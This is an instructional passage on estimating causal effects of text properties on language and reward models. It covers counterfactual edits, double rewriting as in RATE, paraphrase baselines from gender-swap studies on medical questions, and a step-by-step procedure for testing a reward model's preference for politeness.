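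### Evidence for a causal claim

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised experiment. If the insurer installs alarms in 1,000 randomly chosen houses and leaves 1,000 similar houses without them, the two groups will have about the same mix of districts and other characteristics, recorded or not. The expected burglary rates are 3% with alarms and 6% without, and the difference is more than three times its standard error. The experiment needs no predictive model, and its result would contradict the model that had no record of the district.

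Experiments aren't always possible. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to obtain better training data. An observational study can support a causal claim if the researchers:

- state exactly what would change, such as treating a patient at home instead of in intensive care;
- draw a causal graph and defend it with knowledge from outside the dataset;
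- measure the common causes and leave out descendants of the feature if they want its total effect;
- check that comparable cases with different values of the feature exist;
- calculate how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

Researchers could compare pneumonia patients with asthma who were equally ill on arrival but went to hospitals with different admission policies. They would need records of both treatment and outcome, and a reason to believe that the hospitals' patients didn't differ in other ways that affect survival. If every hospital sends all its asthma patients to intensive care, the records contain no evidence about how those patients would fare at home, so any model's prediction of that is an extrapolation.

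## When the feature is a property of a text

A language model takes text as input, and changing a text's politeness means rewriting it. The new version may also be longer or more formal. Even a patient's gender may appear in several places, such as pronouns, a first name and a remark about a husband.

Many studies of this problem concern *reward models*, which take a prompt and a response and return a number, the reward, that estimates how good the response is. Developers use rewards to train language models, so a property that raises the reward tends to become more common in the trained model's answers.

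### Comparing texts with and without the property

The analyst labels each test text as polite or not, runs the reward model on all the texts, and calculates the difference between the two groups' average rewards. This amounts to a test-set plot with only two values on the horizontal axis.

Suppose a reward model gives every response one point plus one more for each 100 words, and ignores everything else. The test set has 1,000 responses:

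| | 200 words | 100 words | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 400 responses, reward 3 | 100 responses, reward 2 | 2.8 |
| Not polite | 100 responses, reward 3 | 400 responses, reward 2 | 2.2 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Polite responses score 0.6 higher on average, and the whole difference comes from length, just as floor area produced the slope for model B. Comparing only responses of the same length gives the correct answer, zero.

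An analyst can control for a text's length because words are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold type, all of which may affect rewards. Tone and level of detail are harder to measure. No two texts differ only in politeness, so the analyst has to match them on a short list of properties. Any property left off the list is a possible confounder, like an input missing from the log.

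Researchers still use the observational method. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots average reward against response length, in quantile bins, and calls the result the reward's sensitivity to length. The paper proposes a new reward model and reports that it is less sensitive to length than other models. If all the models score the same responses, differences between their curves must come from the models. But a flatter curve could mean that the new model responds less to something correlated with length, rather than to length itself.

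*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, as one property that accompanies length. Longer answers can also contain more useful information, so part of the relationship between length and reward reflects real quality.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

A *counterfactual edit* is a rewritten text that differs from the original in one property and, as far as possible, nothing else. The change in the model's output estimates how the model responds to that property in that text.

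*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) is an early large collection of such edits. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant-booking site. Each edit changed what a review conveyed about food, service, ambiance or noise, making that aspect positive, making it negative or removing any sign of it. Together, the originals and edits make up 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most labellers saw the aspect as the editor had intended.

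The researchers then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change, in stars, when an aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of numbers well aligned. The order was the same, but BERT's response to service was about 45% larger than the change in people's ratings.

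The edits can also be used to test methods that rely only on unedited texts. For a BERT model that classified reviews as positive or negative, the researchers measured how far each method's estimate was from the actual change in the model's output. Random guesses had an average error of 0.60, and comparing group averages was only slightly better, at 0.51. Regressing the predictions on all four aspects reduced the error to 0.31, and matching, which used another review with the same aspects as the edited text, reduced it to 0.19.

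Confounding is only part of the reason. Comparing group averages gives the same estimate for every review, while matching and regression take each review's other aspects into account. The ranking also depended on the task and the measure. With five star classes, the errors were 0.82 for group averages, 0.81 for matching and 0.74 for regression. In the two-class task, group averages did slightly better than both alternatives on a measure of direction alone.

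The human edits were often far from minimal. Edit distances peaked at about 28% and 77% of a text's length. One original review said the place was, at heart, a hotel restaurant. To make the review negative about noise, an editor replaced this with a statement that the place was extremely loud, and the rating fell from three stars to one. But the edit also removed the mention of the hotel. Different editors can also make different choices, though in the 176 cases where two edits had the same original and goal, the resulting ratings mostly differed by at most one star.

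*CEBaB* is now mainly of historical interest because its texts are short and its models are old. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the human editors with a causal model. They specify how concepts such as a job applicant's race and qualifications influence one another, and have a language model write a text from the resulting values. To edit a text, they change one concept, recalculate whatever depends on it, and have the language model write the text again with the same template, persona and random influences. Their three datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence.

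Matching was again the best explanation method overall, though it left much room for improvement. This time it used the internal representations of a model trained on the same dataset. Some large language models, such as GPT-4o, responded very little to demographic concepts, possibly because of their safety training.

Toker and colleagues describe their effects as exact, which is true for the process that generated the texts. But if the causal model makes experience depend on age, changing the age also changes the experience. The measured effect is then a total effect, like the total dependence curves of Loftus and colleagues, and doesn't show how the model being studied responds to age alone. The writing model may also choose different incidental wording for the second text.

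### Rewriting every text twice

Language models can also edit existing texts much more cheaply than people can. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice for roughly $60. But such edits are imperfect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and approximates them with language-model rewrites.

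Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the property with the effect of the corrections. Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back again and compare the two rewritten versions. For a polite original, the steps are:

1. Ask the language model to make the response blunt and change nothing else.
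2. Ask it to make the blunt version polite again.
3. Subtract the reward of the blunt version from the reward of the new polite version. The original's reward does not enter the calculation.

For a blunt original, the directions are reversed, and the analyst again subtracts the blunt rewrite's reward from the polite rewrite's.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a property with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly matter to a reward model, and added typos only to reviews that do. These are the rewards for one of them:

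| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0, but comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, adding more typos made the naive difference between groups and the single-rewrite estimate more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

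In a second test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose output should depend little on length. They selected reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. As that share rose, the naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became increasingly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate remained stable.

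### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average, assuming that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that these changes add the same amount to the reward whether or not the text has the property.

The first assumption can easily fail. Take the reward model from the first table, which responds only to length. Suppose the rewriter adds 30 words whenever it makes a response polite and removes 30 whenever it makes one blunt. The polite version in every pair is then 30 words longer than the blunt one, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.3, although the model does not respond to politeness. That estimate is better than the naive difference of 0.6, but it is still wrong unless the analyst counts the extra words as part of being polite.

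If the second assumption fails, the estimate may describe only the cleaned-up texts. Suppose politeness raises the reward by 1 in well-written responses and has no effect in responses full of typos. Since both rewritten versions are free of typos, the method gives an effect of 1 for every response.

The researchers also applied the method to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct biases in an earlier model, including a preference for long responses. The double-rewrite estimates showed less improvement than the naive ones, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

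Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the naive method. Their results are good evidence that the naive estimates overstate the effect of having GPT-4o lengthen a text. They are weaker evidence about length in general, because GPT-4o may lengthen an answer by padding it, while a person who writes a longer answer may include more facts. No one knows the true effects for these reward models, so the known-answer tests are the stronger part of the argument.

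### Harmless rewording also changes answers

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) object in *Compared to What?* that even a careful edit to a patient's gender also changes the wording, and that language models can respond to wording that has nothing to do with gender. In causal inference, such an edit is called a *compound treatment* because it combines the change of interest with other changes.

They demonstrated this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, after removing those where gender mattered clinically. They swapped every gendered term and measured the *flip rate*, the share of questions for which the model's answer changed. For comparison, they had another language model paraphrase one sentence of each question, which changed about the same fraction of *tokens* (the words or word parts a model processes) as the gender swap.

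| Model | Flip rate after gender swap | Flip rate after paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version with 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 version with 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Harmless rewording changed almost as many of the smaller model's answers as the gender swap did, so the 14.9% alone doesn't show that gender strongly influences that model. For the larger model, the gender swap had a detectable effect beyond that of rewording, equal to about 13 of the 919 questions.

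Larger rewordings can flip more answers. On questions about whether patients could manage their condition at home, another model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had the paraphrasing model try to change the same share of tokens as each edit, to within half a percentage point.

They then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had reported that gender and writing style affect models' medical advice. Two Llama models answered three questions about each of 100 patient descriptions. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain or added colourful language. They compared these edits with the paraphrases on five measures of change, making 120 comparisons in total. Only five were statistically significant, all for colourful language and the smaller model.

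The researchers checked that their tests weren't too strict by swapping the patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after paraphrasing. So the tests can detect a very large effect, but with 100 descriptions they can easily miss a modest one. If two flip rates are both about 10% and the flips are independent, the 95% interval for their difference is about ±8 percentage points. The correction for multiple tests makes small effects harder still to detect.

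### What the paraphrase baseline repairs

A paraphrase baseline keeps us from mistakenly attributing every changed answer to the property. Repeating the same question isn't enough. In the MedPerturb experiment, the edit changed the output more than repeated sampling did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 the change didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline.

However, two edits with the same flip rate can have different effects. Suppose harmless rewording changes a model's advice for 140 of 1,000 patients, 70 from "visit a clinic" to "stay at home" and 70 the other way. Changing the patients from male to female also changes the advice for 140, but always from "visit a clinic" to "stay at home". Both flip rates are 14%, but only the second edit reduces the number of patients told to visit a clinic, by 140. Measures of how far the output probabilities moved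 would be more sensitive to small changes, but they also ignore direction.

An analyst who suspects a particular direction should therefore average the signed changes. Yang and colleagues did this with 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking a language model to name each person's profession. Swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the person in a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which is strong evidence of a small bias. The log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

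In a signed average, random reactions to wording tend to cancel, while any systematic side effect of editing remains. Double rewriting removes side effects that both rewrites share. The paraphrase baseline shows how much the output varies when the meaning stays the same. The two methods address different errors, and an analyst can use both.

Neither separates the property from the words that express it. If a gender swap has a larger effect than paraphrasing, the excess could come from the patient's gender or from the particular new words. Yang and colleagues say their tests estimate an average effect over the particular edits used. A more direct check is to express the same change in several ways, for example through pronouns alone and through an explicit statement, and see whether the effect is stable.

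The baseline can also be too high. A paraphrase of a medical description may change its emphasis and so justify a different answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from paraphrasing, which is weaker than evidence that the edit has no effect.

### A procedure for texts

The example here is whether a reward model favours politeness in a company's customer-service replies.

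1. **Define the property.** Write down what counts as polite and whether extra words, such as a greeting, belong to it. The instruction to the rewriter has to match this definition.
2. **Test for associated properties.** Compare polite and blunt replies on length, typos, formatting and topic. In the first table, polite responses averaged 180 words and the others 120, so the naive difference could not be trusted.
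3. **Edit in both directions.** Rewrite every reply twice and keep all three versions. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to do this.
4. **Check the edits.** Ask people who don't know the intended direction to label a sample. Then compare the rewards of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten replies, because a difference reveals unwanted changes. This comparison would miss a rewriter that adds 30 words and then removes them, so also compare word counts within each pair.
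5. **Compare with neutral rewording.** Paraphrase the same replies with edits of the same size. Report the average signed change as well as the flip rate or another measure of size, each with an interval.
6. **Report the population of texts.** State where the replies came from and how many the analysis excluded. Give separate results for polite replies made blunt and blunt replies made polite, since the two effects can differ.

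Checking the edits matters even more when developers train on the edited texts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that adds a superficial property to the worse of two responses and trains the reward model to keep preferring the better one. If the edit also makes the worse response less accurate, the model can learn to rely on accuracy in those pairs and still prefer the superficial property. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which used edited medical questions to test whether models' explanations were faithful, lists automated checking of the edits for errors as future work.

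Some texts are unsuitable because the property doesn't apply to them. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the result was a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". Few people write like that, so the reward for such a text is an extrapolation. Excluding these texts makes the estimate more meaningful but limits it to texts that can plausibly have either value of the property.
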